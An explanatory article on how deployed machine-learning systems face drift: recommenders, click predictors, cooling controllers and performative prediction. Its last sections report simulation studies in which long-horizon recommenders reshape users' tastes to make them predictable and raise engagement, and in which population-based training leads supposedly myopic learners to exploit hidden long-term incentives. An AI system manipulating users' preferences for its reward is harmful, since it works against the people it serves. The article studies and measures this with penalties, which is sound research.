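# When the world changes after deployment: drift in recommenders, language models and building controllers, and learning in service

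## What does it mean for a deployed system's world to change?

A machine-learning system learns from data gathered in one period and then works in a later one. *Drift* is any change in between, either in the data the system receives or in the surroundings it acts on. Something as ordinary as an inaccurate temperature sensor can cause it. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a learned controller that DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane tried on the cooling plants of two facilities. The temperature sensors there gradually lost their calibration, and when some were recalibrated, their readings jumped although the water temperature had not changed. A controller trained before the recalibration and never updated would keep choosing settings as if the sensors still read the way they had during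 training.

### What can change in the data

A *distribution* gives how often each kind of input, outcome or situation occurs. For a system that predicts an output y from an input x, the one that matters is the joint distribution P(x, y), the frequency of each pairing of an input with its correct output. It splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is how often each input occurs. P(y|x) is the probability of each output given the input, which is what a predictor tries to learn. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) counts any difference in the joint distribution of x and y between two dates as drift. In its example of how differently P(x) and P(y|x) can change, a classifier sorts property news for a reader looking for a flat to live in. Articles on dwelling houses are relevant to her, and articles on holiday homes are not.

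Suppose the news portal hires a new editor and the writing style changes. The reader's interests are the same, so P(x) has changed but P(y|x) has not. The literature calls this change in the inputs alone covariate shift or virtual drift. A classifier that had learned P(y|x) correctly for every possible article would still be correct. Real classifiers learn it well only for the kind of wording that was common in their training data, and the new style may fall outside it.

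Now suppose a housing crisis brings more articles on dwelling houses and fewer on holiday homes. This changes the frequency of outcomes, P(y), and is usually called label shift or prior probability shift. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) shifts too, although the reader wants exactly what she wanted before. The kinds of change are therefore less separable than their names suggest. To use invented numbers, say one article in five used to be relevant, and the phrase "close to schools" is four times as common in relevant articles as in the rest. An article with that phrase then has an even chance of being relevant, because the prior odds of 1 to 4 are multiplied by 4. Once half of all articles are relevant, the same phrase implies a chance of 80 per cent.

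Finally, she buys a house and starts planning a holiday. The same articles should now get the opposite label. This is *concept drift*, a change in the relation between inputs and the correct output. It is harder to notice than the other kinds of drift because the articles can look the same as before, so the system can detect it only from feedback, such as what she clicks on.

The terminology is inconsistent. Gama and colleagues call this last case "real" concept drift and use "concept drift" alone for any change in the joint distribution. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists many alternatives, including "concept shift", "conditional shift" and "permanent drift". The division itself applies well across fields. In radiology, according to *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, the inputs change when the patient population grows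 older, the outcomes change when an epidemic makes a disease more common, and the concept changes when a hospital revises its diagnostic protocol.

Drift also varies in pace. It is sudden when a plant replaces a sensor with one that is calibrated differently, and recurring when an earlier state returns, as with seasons or fashions. Gradual drift is harder to define, and *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) drew several curves that earlier definitions could not clearly class as gradual or not. One source of confusion is that the word "gradual" covers two processes, which *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) separates. In incremental drift, the mechanism behind the data changes a little at every step, as when a sensor wears out. In gradual drift proper, an old and a new mechanism coexist for a while, as when a reader who has moved on to holiday homes keeps going back to the flats.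 The difference matters when fitting a new model partway through the change, because the latest data describe the present state in incremental drift but a mixture of two states in gradual drift. A single anomalous reading is not drift, and a system that adapted to it would perform worse.

### From predicting to acting

Unlike the news classifier, which only predicts, a cooling controller takes actions that help determine the conditions it faces next. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such systems. At each step an *agent* (the learning program) observes a *state*, takes an *action*, and receives a *reward*, a number it learns to maximize over time. In the plant that Luo and colleagues controlled, a step lasts five minutes. The state is an array of about 50 measurements such as temperatures and flow rates, the action specifies a dozen settings such as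 temperature targets and which machines run, and the reward is minus the energy consumed. A *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that maps states to actions.

Because an action can pay off late, the agent adds up future rewards, usually with less weight on distant ones:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. With five-minute steps and γ = 0.99, for example, a reward an hour away counts for 89 per cent of its full value and a reward a day away for about 6 per cent.

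A *Markov decision process* (MDP) combines all of this: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function r, the discount factor, and transition probabilities p(s′|s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the standard version, p and r never change. Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020), in *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings*, note that if rewards are bounded and p and r stay constant, there is a best policy that depends on the state alone. In theory, this justifies training a policy once and then freezing it, because the best policy stays the same over time.

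A setting is *non-stationary* when that condition fails. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) gives both functions a time index, p_t(s′|s, a) and r_t(s, a, s′). The best policy then generally changes over time too, so a *fixed policy*, one whose parameters do not change after deployment, is the best only in special cases.

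On its own this definition is too permissive to be of much use. If p_t can be anything at all from one moment to the next, yesterday's experience is no guide to tomorrow. Lecarpentier and Rachelson therefore assume that the environment changes at a bounded rate, or in mathematical terms that it is Lipschitz continuous in time. For any two times t and u:

W₁(p_t(·|s, a), p_u(·|s, a)) ≤ L_p |t − u|

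|r_t(s, a, s′) − r_u(s, a, s′)| ≤ L_r |t − u|

L_p and L_r are constants that limit how fast the environment can change. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. If an action used to bring the water to exactly 7.0 degrees and now brings it to exactly 7.2, the distance is 0.2. Other common measures don't show how far the temperature moved. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite whenever two distributions have no outcome in common, and total variation gives the same value for a move to 7.2 degrees as for a move to 17.

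If an agent has only a *snapshot*, the model of the environment as it stands now, this assumption guarantees that the true transition probabilities k steps later will lie within L_p × k of the snapshot. The agent can then plan for the worst case inside that range. The assumption is quite realistic for a heat exchanger that slowly clogs with scale over months or years. It is much less realistic for the day someone cleans the exchanger or recalibrates a sensor, because the inequality allows a jump within a single step only if L_p is very large, and a very large L_p rules out almost nothing.

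### Where the change comes from

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues for agents that never stop learning, lists four sources of change after deployment. A service that assigns drivers to passengers can illustrate all four.

- The agent's own actions. Sending a driver across town moves the driver, so the next request meets a different map of free cars. Behdin and colleagues give the case of a recommender whose suggestions alter what its users like. Drift that the system itself causes is *induced drift*.
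- Outside changes in dynamics. Winter comes, roadworks close a bridge, the cars get older. This is *external drift*, which would have happened without the system.
- Changing goals. The company decides that short waits now matter more than revenue, or the city passes a new rule. The streets and the passengers are as they were; r_t has changed and p_t has not.
- Situations never met in training. A stadium concert produces a crowd with no counterpart in the training data.

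Unlike the others, the last item on the list can occur without any change in the world, because training is finite and did not cover the situation. Behdin and colleagues regard such novelty as inevitable, based on what they call the Big World Hypothesis, that real environments are too complex for any agent to represent in full. They grant exceptions, such as a checkers program that has provably solved the game and so has nothing left to learn.

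Arguably, the first item is not non-stationarity either, because if the state includes every driver's position, the effect of a dispatch is an ordinary transition in an MDP. In a sense, the same is true of every non-stationary MDP, which becomes stationary if its state includes the date, as Lecarpentier and Rachelson point out. But an agent cannot return to a past date to try a different action, as it can with a street corner. Behdin and colleagues model this by letting the environment respond to the entire history of actions and observations, no part of which ever recurs. The classification makes little difference to a policy that is already frozen, because in either case it meets situations its training did not cover.

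### How common is ageing?

An early attempt to count comes from Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They took 32 datasets: temperature and humidity in Basel, waiting times at four hospital outpatient facilities, departure delays at 15 American airports, and the closing prices of 11 stocks. To each they applied four standard methods (ridge regression, random forests, gradient boosting and a neural network), which makes 128 pairs. They then ran 20,000 simulated deployments. Each one trained a model on the year of data before a randomly chosen date t₀ and tested it on data from dT days later. The yardstick was the relative error

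E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error of the predictions. A value of 1 means the model is as good as on the day of its training, and 2 means its error has doubled. Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91 per cent of the pairs. Some models slid slowly, some held up for a long time and then failed abruptly, and some stayed accurate on average while their individual errors became more and more erratic.

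The 91 per cent figure calls for caution because the paper gives no numerical cut-off for degradation, so a pair that got slightly worse may count as much as one that collapsed. The 32 datasets are also not independent, since 15 cover airports and 11 cover stocks. Random forests may have degraded on the stock data simply because they cannot predict a price higher than any they saw in training, so their forecasts will eventually be too low in a rising market. However, the study excluded every dataset with abrupt changes and kept only pairs that initially predicted well, so the figure describes fairly calm conditions.

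Vela and colleagues argued that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift, and that drift can trigger ageing but not fully explain it. Their best evidence is a weather dataset on which the neural network began to fail after a year while ridge regression stayed accurate. This shows how much the choice of model matters, but it doesn't show ageing without drift, because the expected error of a fixed model depends only on the model and on P(x, y). If the error keeps climbing, P(x, y) has changed, even if a plot of the target looks stable.

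Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, support the point about model choice with newer measurements. They trained models on all data up to a cut-off date, tested them on every later period, and compared the average later score with the score on the period just learned. One task was to tell male from female in American school portraits from 1905 to 2013. A convolutional network (a type built to pick up local visual detail) fell from about 93 per cent accuracy to about 79, while a plain network without that structure started at only 69 per cent but lost half as much, around 7 points. When models predicted ratings from product reviews, those that fit their own period most closely also generally lost the most afterwards. Most models that sorted scientific abstracts by subject lost only about 3 points over 25 years. However, all the text models used pretrained language encoders that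 had already learned vocabulary from years the test treated as the future, which probably made their losses look smaller.

Neither study covers the language-model agents now in service, which keep notes between sessions. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) reports that such agents can deteriorate even when their weights are frozen, because their stored memory drifts as they compress, revise and maintain it. Their replies can remain well formed, so the decline is easy to miss.

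## Why do recommenders go out of date?

A recommender stores a list of numbers for every user and another for every item, all learned from past behaviour. It combines a user's list with an item's to predict, for example, how many stars she would give a film or how likely she is to click on an advertisement. It then shows her the items with the highest predictions.

Much of what those numbers describe changes for reasons outside the system. New products draw attention away from old ones, and shopping follows seasons and holidays. Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, also describes changes in individual users. A fan of psychological thrillers moves on to crime dramas within a year, a customer who used three stars to mean "neutral" now gives them to films she disliked, and members of a household take turns on one account. A new label next to the stars can also change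 how people rate films when their taste hasn't changed. Koren mainly argues that these changes happen at different times and in different directions for each user. Methods that look for a single drift in the whole population therefore miss most of them.

### A model with dates in it

Koren used more than 100 million ratings that Netflix had released for a competition. About half a million customers had rated 17,770 films between the end of 1999 and the end of 2005. Koren measured accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual stars. Each customer's test ratings came later than their training ratings, so a model that ignored drift would lose accuracy.

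Without time, the prediction for user u and film i is

r̂ = μ + b_u + b_i + q_i · p_u

Here μ is the average of all ratings, and the *biases* b_u and b_i are how far this user's and this film's ratings usually differ from it. In Koren's example, the average is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is usually rated 0.5 stars above average, and Joe usually rates films 0.3 stars below average, so the prediction before the last term is 3.9 stars. The last term adds Joe's personal taste. q_i and p_u are lists of numbers called factors. One factor might correspond to action, with q_i holding how much action the film has and p_u how much Joe likes action. The model multiplies the two numbers for each factor and adds up the results.

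Koren then let the biases depend on the date t:

b_i(t) = b_i + b_i,Bin(t)

b_u(t) = b_u + α_u dev_u(t) + b_u,t

The popularity of a film changes slowly, so he divided the six years into 30 bins of about ten weeks and gave each film a separate correction per bin. Users are less steady. The term α_u dev_u(t) is a slow trend with a slope α_u learned for each user. Here dev_u(t) is the number of days between t and the average date of the user's ratings, raised to the power 0.4 and made negative for earlier dates. Because of the exponent, ten times as many days shift the bias only two and a half times as far. The term b_u,t is a separate correction for each day on which the user rated anything, an average of 40 days per user. Each taste factor in p_u has the same three parts (a constant, a trend and a daily correction), while q_i stays constant because the film doesn't change.

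To find out which changes matter, Koren left out the taste term and let one more thing vary at a time:

| What may change over time | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9799 |
| Film biases | 0.9771 |
| Also user biases, as a slow trend | 0.9731 |
| Also user biases, day by day | 0.9605 |
| Also how widely each user spreads ratings | 0.9555 |

Just over half of the improvement comes from the daily corrections. Koren found that a user's ratings on a single day tend to cluster around one value, perhaps because of the user's mood or because someone else in the household was using the account. He also tried corrections for seasons and days of the week, but they did not significantly improve predictions for films.

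Daily corrections help predict future ratings, even though the correction for a future day is unknown and is set to zero. In a later version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren explains that they help by cleaning the training data. If a user gave unusually high ratings one day, that day's correction accounts for the increase, so it doesn't distort the estimate of her long-term taste.

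With the taste term included, the time-dependent model reached an RMSE of 0.8799, compared with 0.8911 for the same model without time. A time-dependent model with only 10 factors also beat a plain factor model with 200. Netflix's own system, Cinematch, scored 0.9514, and the prize required a 10 per cent improvement on that score. Modelling time raised the improvement from 6.3 to 7.5 per cent. This is a considerable gain in a contest that took almost three years to win, but it overstates the benefit for recommendations, because user biases account for about two-thirds of the improvement in the table. On any given day, a user's bias adds the same amount to her predicted rating for every film, so correcting it makes the predictions more accurate without changing which films rank highest.

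The most useful practical finding may be that giving old data less weight, a common remedy for drift, can make predictions less accurate. Koren tried many rates of decay, and accuracy was best with no decay at all, although users' tastes clearly did change. The average user had rated only 208 films, and old ratings still carry information about the films. If many people liked the same two films in the same week of 2001, the films probably have something in common, even if those people's tastes have since changed. Koren therefore gave errors on old ratings full weight when training a second model, which predicts a rating from the user's ratings of similar films. But he reduced the influence of an old rating on the prediction by multiplying it by e^(−β_u Δt), where Δt is the time between the old rating and the one being predicted, and β_u is a decay rate learned for each user. This reduced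 the RMSE from 0.9002 to 0.8885.

### The jump of early 2004

In early 2004 the average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6. Koren considered three explanations. Netflix might have become better at matching people with films. Customers might have changed what they meant by a rating, for instance if they used to give five stars to a "superb movie" and now gave them to a film they "loved". The many customers who joined from 2004 onwards might also have been easier to please than the early adopters. He could rule out this last explanation because customers who had been rating since before 2003 also started giving higher ratings.

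To compare the other two explanations, Koren split the model's predictions into biases and a taste term. Better matching of films to users should raise the taste term, and a change in what users meant by the stars should raise the biases. The taste term climbed steadily from early 2004, while the biases jumped once. Koren concluded that matching had kept improving and that something else, which he didn't identify, had shifted the rating scale. Lecture slides from UC San Diego attribute the jump to a change in Netflix's interface. An interface change would fit a single jump, but Koren's analysis doesn't establish that it was the cause. The improved matching is partly induced drift, since Cinematch's suggestions drove 60 per cent of rentals.

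Ratings also rise with a film's age. Koren applied the same split to films whose first rating was at least 1,500 days old, to exclude the jump of 2004. The taste term rose with age but the biases did not, which suggests that older films are not simply better. He suggests that people will watch a new film even if it doesn't suit them but choose an old one with care. If so, an old film's high average comes from a self-selected audience, and a recommender that applied that average to all users would overrate the film for everyone else.

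### What a delay costs

Koren's model describes past changes but does not try to forecast future ones, which he considered too difficult with so little data per user. Someone therefore has to keep updating it, and how often depends on how fast its accuracy declines. The available measurements of that decline come from advertising, where even a small loss of accuracy costs money. *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) explains that advertisers bid and pay only for measurable responses such as clicks. The platform therefore needs the items' click probabilities, not just their ranking, so a shift that leaves the ranking unchanged can still do harm.

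Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, measured how much delayed updates hurt the recommendation system of that name at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. They took seven days of click records published by the advertising company Criteo and trained a standard click-prediction model on the first five days. They then split the last two days into 10, 50 or 100 consecutive pieces. For each piece, they copied the newest parameters into the model that serves predictions, tested that model on the piece, and then used the piece for further training. The serving model thus received new parameters about every five hours, every hour or every half hour. For comparison, they tested a model that stopped learning after day five.

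Liu and colleagues measured accuracy as AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen clicked ad higher than a randomly chosen unclicked one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. The frozen model scored about 79.4. Updates every five hours raised this to 79.66, hourly updates to 79.78, and half-hourly updates to 79.80. Most of the gain came with the five-hourly updates, and moving from hourly to half-hourly updates added only 0.02 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, and in production they update part of the model every minute, but this experiment gives little reason to expect much improvement from intervals shorter than half an hour.

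Liu and colleagues found a far larger effect in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, where continuous training improved AUC over batch training by between 14 and 18 per cent on each of seven days. In the Criteo experiment the improvement was less than half a per cent. They don't explain the gap or report how old the batch-trained model was. The frozen Criteo model was never more than two days old, so a difference in age may explain much of the gap. The ads and users on a live platform may also turn over faster than those in the Criteo data. Both results come from click predictors of 2022, and newer kinds of recommender may go out of date at a different rate.

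### From a click to a changed parameter

To learn within minutes, a platform has to turn users' behaviour into training data while people are still using the service. Monolith does this in five steps.

1. When a user opens the app, the system logs the *features* of the request, which are the facts the model used for its prediction. If she clicks or buys, it logs that action in a separate queue.
2. A program called the joiner pairs each action with the right features by means of a unique key for each request, because the two streams can arrive in any order. Each pair becomes a training example.
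3. Unclicked items can outnumber clicked ones by orders of magnitude, so the system keeps only a sample of them.
4. A training machine reads the new examples and adjusts its copy of the parameters.
5. At regular intervals the system copies changed parameters to the machines that answer users.

The sampling in step 3 makes clicks look more common than they are. If 1 per cent of items get a click and the system keeps one unclicked item in ten, the true odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 9.9 in the training data, so the model would predict a click rate of about 9 per cent. Monolith corrects the odds when it serves a prediction, in this example by dividing them by ten.

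Step 5 is hard because a model can take up several terabytes and must keep serving requests while it is updated. Nearly all of that space holds *embeddings*, the lists of numbers for individual users and items. Only a few embeddings change in any given minute, so Monolith sends just those. In the paper's example, 100,000 embeddings change each minute, and at 1,024 numbers each and 4 bytes per number, the update is about 400 megabytes. The weights that all users share change more slowly, so Monolith copies them once a day, when traffic is lowest. The serving model therefore combines embeddings that are minutes old with shared weights that can be a day old, but Liu and colleagues saw no conspicuous loss from the mismatch.

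Monolith's developers tolerate losing a day of learning on a few machines, so they back up the training machines only once a day. By the paper's calculation, with 1,000 machines and 15 million daily users, one machine fails every ten days and erases a day of updates for 15,000 people. That is one user in a thousand, so average accuracy hardly changes, although a day's delay for everyone might reduce accuracy much more.

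Changes in the catalogue need a different solution. Many systems store embeddings in a fixed-size table, so more users and items share rows as new ones arrive. Monolith gives each user and item its own row and deletes rows that have been inactive for a set time. It admits an item only after a minimum number of appearances, which saves memory on items that will never matter but also delays new items that later become popular.

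A recommender can't learn quickly from feedback that arrives late, such as a purchase made several days after the user saw the product. Monolith keeps the features of recent requests in memory and moves older ones to disk, where the joiner can still find them when the purchase arrives. The system's designers must still decide how the model should treat the request in the meantime. Waiting days before using each example keeps the model days behind, but counting every silence as a "no" makes it underestimate how often people buy.

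One solution is to accept the false negatives and correct for them afterwards. The system records a "no" for every item it shows and adds a "yes" whenever a response arrives. Out of N items with a true response rate p, it ends up with N negative and pN positive examples. The share of positives is then b = p / (1 + p), which is what the model learns to predict, and solving for p gives

p = b / (1 − b)

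If the true rate is 25 per cent, b is 20 per cent, and the formula turns it back into 25. Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* compares this kind of calibration with other training objectives on the company's data. Relative cross-entropy, the percentage by which a model improves on always predicting the average rate, was 13.58 with calibration and 7.81 with ordinary training. Two other corrections for late feedback did practically as well, so which correction is used seems to matter less than using one at all.

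### Telling improvement from a change in the crowd

A click predictor can compare each forecast with what the user did, but a reinforcement learner receives only a reward, which depends on the visitors as well as on its own choices. Suppose 2 per cent of visitors to an online shop usually buy something. The learner tries a new way of ranking products on the day a sale begins, and the share rises to 3 per cent. The reward does not show whether the ranking or the sale caused the rise, and the learner's next update will favour the new ranking either way.

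Chen, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environment with Application to Online Recommendation*, proposed two remedies, which *A Survey on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Data Processing and Analytics* (2021) describes. One concerns *replay*, the common practice of storing past experience and drawing random samples from it for each update. A random sample of recent experience reflects whoever happened to visit, perhaps mostly students in the evening and pensioners in the morning. Chen and colleagues instead divided customers into groups, or strata, by attributes that change little, such as age and gender, and sampled from each. Groups with more weighted variance contribute more samples. In the textbook version of this rule, group h receives a number of samples

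n_h ∝ W_h σ_h

where W_h is the group's share of all customers and σ_h the standard deviation of its rewards. If two groups are equally large but rewards vary three times as much in one of them, that group supplies three-quarters of the sample. Weighting each group's average by W_h then gives an estimate that doesn't move just because more students than usual came by.

Stratified replay cannot deal with the sale, which changes how people behave in every group. For that, Chen and colleagues used a benchmark. A model trained offline provides a reference policy for a subset of customers, and the learner subtracts their current reward from its own:

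r′ = r − r_benchmark

If 3.0 per cent of the agent's customers and 2.9 per cent of the benchmark customers buy something on the day of the sale, the agent gets credit for 0.1 points instead of a full point.

The subtraction works best if outside events add the same amount to both rewards. A sale that multiplies all purchases by 1.5 also multiplies the agent's advantage by 1.5, so some of the distortion remains. The benchmark is also noisy. With 10,000 visitors in the benchmark group and a purchase rate of 3 per cent, its standard error is about 0.17 percentage points, which is larger than the advantage being measured. A larger group would reduce the noise, but more customers would then get recommendations from an older policy.

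Better sampling may not be enough where conditions change a lot from one day to the next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding* (2018) deals with agents that bid for advertising space in automated auctions. The numbers of auctions and user visits can differ so much between two days that a model trained on one day performs badly on the next. An earlier bidding system introduced a sampling method to address this problem, but according to the 2018 paper, it is still difficult to guarantee the same environment on different days. Engineers also have to divide their attention between non-stationarity and other problems. For one recommender with millions of items, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists non-stationarity last among the obstacles, after problems such as biased and patchy logs and the need to explore without annoying users.

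Engineers evaluating a learned recommender also have to separate the system's effect from changes in its users' behaviour. They usually run an A/B test, which resembles the benchmark group. Two randomly chosen groups of users get different systems during the same days, so a sale or a holiday affects both. In one such test, described in the 2026 survey, Ji and colleagues used reinforcement learning to promote new items on the Chinese shopping platform Taobao. They added a learned score, based on each item's history of exposure and sales, to the ranking. Over one week, new items got 8.67 per cent more page views and 18.03 per cent more sales by value than under a ranking by predicted clicks. These gains count new items only, so some of them may be views and sales that older products lost. The test also began on January 26, 2021, shortly before Chinese New Year. Comparing two groups in the same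 week removes the holiday's overall effect on sales, but it can't show whether the advantage would be as large in an ordinary week.

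## What happens when a recommender changes the people it learns from?

A recommender learns from how people respond to items that an earlier version selected. An item that the earlier version never showed has no clicks, however much people would have liked it. The old model therefore shapes the new one's training data even if nobody's tastes change. As Interconnects' *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021) points out, a longer wait between updates gives the current model more time to influence the next training set.

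The people can change too. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two ways this happens. A news site that runs inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, which changes P(x), the mix of users. Reading a false story also makes people more likely to believe it, and presumably more interested in similar stories later. That changes P(y|x), so it is induced concept drift. Retraining can catch up with external drift in tastes because the new model doesn't affect it, but when the drift is induced, each new model changes the users again.

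### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this chase comes to an end. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky charges her a higher interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. In place of one fixed distribution, they write D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Retraining then picks the parameters that would have worked best on the data produced under the previous model:

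θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(Z; θ)

Z is a data point, ℓ is the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction), and E is the average over the distribution in the subscript.

Suppose a video site predicts how many hours a week its average user will spend on cooking videos, and promotes them more when the prediction θ is higher. Users then watch a + bθ hours on average. Here a is what they would watch without promotion, and b is the extra viewing that each predicted hour brings about. With squared error, the best single prediction is the average, so each retraining gives

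θ′ = a + bθ

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a first prediction of 0 leads to predictions of 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The predictions approach 2, because predicting 2 hours produces 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 hours of viewing. With b = 1.2 the sequence is 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37, and each increase is 20 per cent larger than the one before. In practice the growth would stop when users ran out of time. The effect can also be negative, as when a forecast of heavy traffic keeps drivers at home. With b = −0.5 the predictions go 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75 and settle at two-thirds, but with b = −1 they alternate between 0 and 1 for ever.

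The general result of Perdomo and colleagues depends on three constants:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes: W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖. W₁ is the same Wasserstein distance that Lecarpentier and Rachelson used to limit change over time.
- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.
- The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If the loss is a bowl, a large γ means steep sides.

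Suppose the deployed parameters change by a distance d. The data then move by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most (εβ/γ)d. If ε < γ/β, this is less than d, so successive models get closer together and converge to a single point. For the squared error (y − θ)², the slope is 2(θ − y), so β and γ are both 2. In the cooking example ε is the absolute value of b, and retraining converges when b lies between −1 and 1.

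Retraining can fail to converge if any of these conditions is missing. With a linear loss, which has no curvature, the model can jump between two extremes forever, however weakly it influences the data. This limits how far the theorem applies to large recommenders, because a neural network's loss is generally not even convex in its parameters. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), a single stable model may not exist in such cases, or may be computationally intractable to find. A mixture of several models can still be approximately stable, however the population responds.

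The basic theory also assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution. This assumption excludes external drift and any lasting effect of earlier models. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) covers extensions that relax it, including one with time-dependent effects and one in which inaccurate predictions reduce people's trust in the system. Retraining converges in these settings too, if the population's response is regular enough.

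### A stable model may not be the most accurate one

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if it minimizes its average loss on the data it produces itself:

PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} ℓ(Z; θ)

In the cooking example, a prediction of 2 hours is both stable and optimal, as long as the spread of viewing times around the average stays the same. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how stable and optimal predictions can differ, and the same mathematics applies to clicks. Suppose 70 per cent of football fans and 30 per cent of other users would click on a football video if the site had no influence on them. The model predicts a click rate of 0.5 + θ for fans and 0.5 − θ for the others, and these predictions raise the fans' true click rate by 0.2θ and lower the others' by the same amount.

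The stable model has θ = 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. It predicts click rates of 75 and 25 per cent for the two groups, which are the true rates. The optimal model has θ = 0.2/(1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.33. It predicts 83 and 17 per cent, but the true rates are 77 and 23 per cent. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188 for the stable model. This is because the optimal model pushes the groups' click rates closer to 0 and 100 per cent, where clicks are less random, and this reduces the error by more than the model's bias increases it.

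If the influence is weak, the two models are close. Perdomo and colleagues prove that they are at most 2L_zε/γ apart, where L_z limits how fast the loss changes with the data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) uses the term "outcome performativity" for cases like the football and cooking examples, in which the model changes the outcomes but not the distribution of inputs.

Both criteria measure prediction error, not whether the change is good for users. Once the cooking site has reached its stable point, its predictions are accurate and a drift alarm would detect nothing, but its users watch twice as much as they would have without promotion.

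### Why predictable users are worth more

In the football example, retraining stops at the stable model because each round treats the latest data as fixed. A reinforcement learner instead maximizes the rewards that follow from its own actions, including those from users it has changed.

Suppose a user picks one of two videos at each step, and the system earns 1 if she picks her favourite and 0 otherwise. While her choices are erratic, she picks the favourite 73 per cent of the time. If they became consistent, she would pick it 98 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the system can make her consistent by first showing her ten weaker selections that earn only 0.5 each. It loses 2.3 in total over those ten steps and then earns an extra 0.25 per step, so it recovers the loss after about ten more steps. This is worthwhile for a system with a discount factor of 0.99, but not for a *myopic* system,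 which counts only the current step.

The two percentages follow from the choice rule in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). Carroll and colleagues mention that some tastes may also be worth more to a recommender because it has more content for them, or because people engage more when they feel strongly about a topic. To see what a learner would do, they simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle, all starting near 130 degrees. Choices were most consistent near 270 degrees, with a second, weaker peak at 80. At each step, the users shifted their tastes towards what they expected the system to offer, following a model from economics.

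Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender's selections separately against the users' tastes at the time, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
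| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-horizon system got the most engagement, but its selections had no value when judged by the users' initial tastes. It had moved almost everyone to the same region of the circle, and the myopic system did so less strongly. Carroll and colleagues made the penalized versions by adding the other two scores to the reward. This reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30 per cent and kept users much closer to where they would otherwise have been. The penalized versions were trained to raise those two scores, so their improvement on them is expected. The more informative result is how little engagement they lost.

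A real platform can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model of how tastes change, using only simulated logs of what users saw and chose. Such logs come from older recommenders. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* that most methods for judging a new policy from old data assume that the policy's actions don't cause drift. Carroll and colleagues' model still ranked the unpenalized and penalized long-horizon systems correctly, although it overrated the unpenalized one.

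All of this happened in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues designed the environment so that a reinforcement learner would act on the incentive. They say nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

Making recommenders myopic may not solve the problem, because Krueger and colleagues found that a learner can act on long-term incentives even when its designers set it to ignore future rewards. In one of their tests, an agent plays a game against its past self. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it a full point at the next step. An agent with a discount factor of 0 counts only the immediate reward, so it should never cooperate, and agents trained with a basic reinforcement learning method almost never did.

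This changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their settings. Learners that happened to cooperate scored higher because they benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they spread through the population. Large populations and frequent replacement made this more likely.

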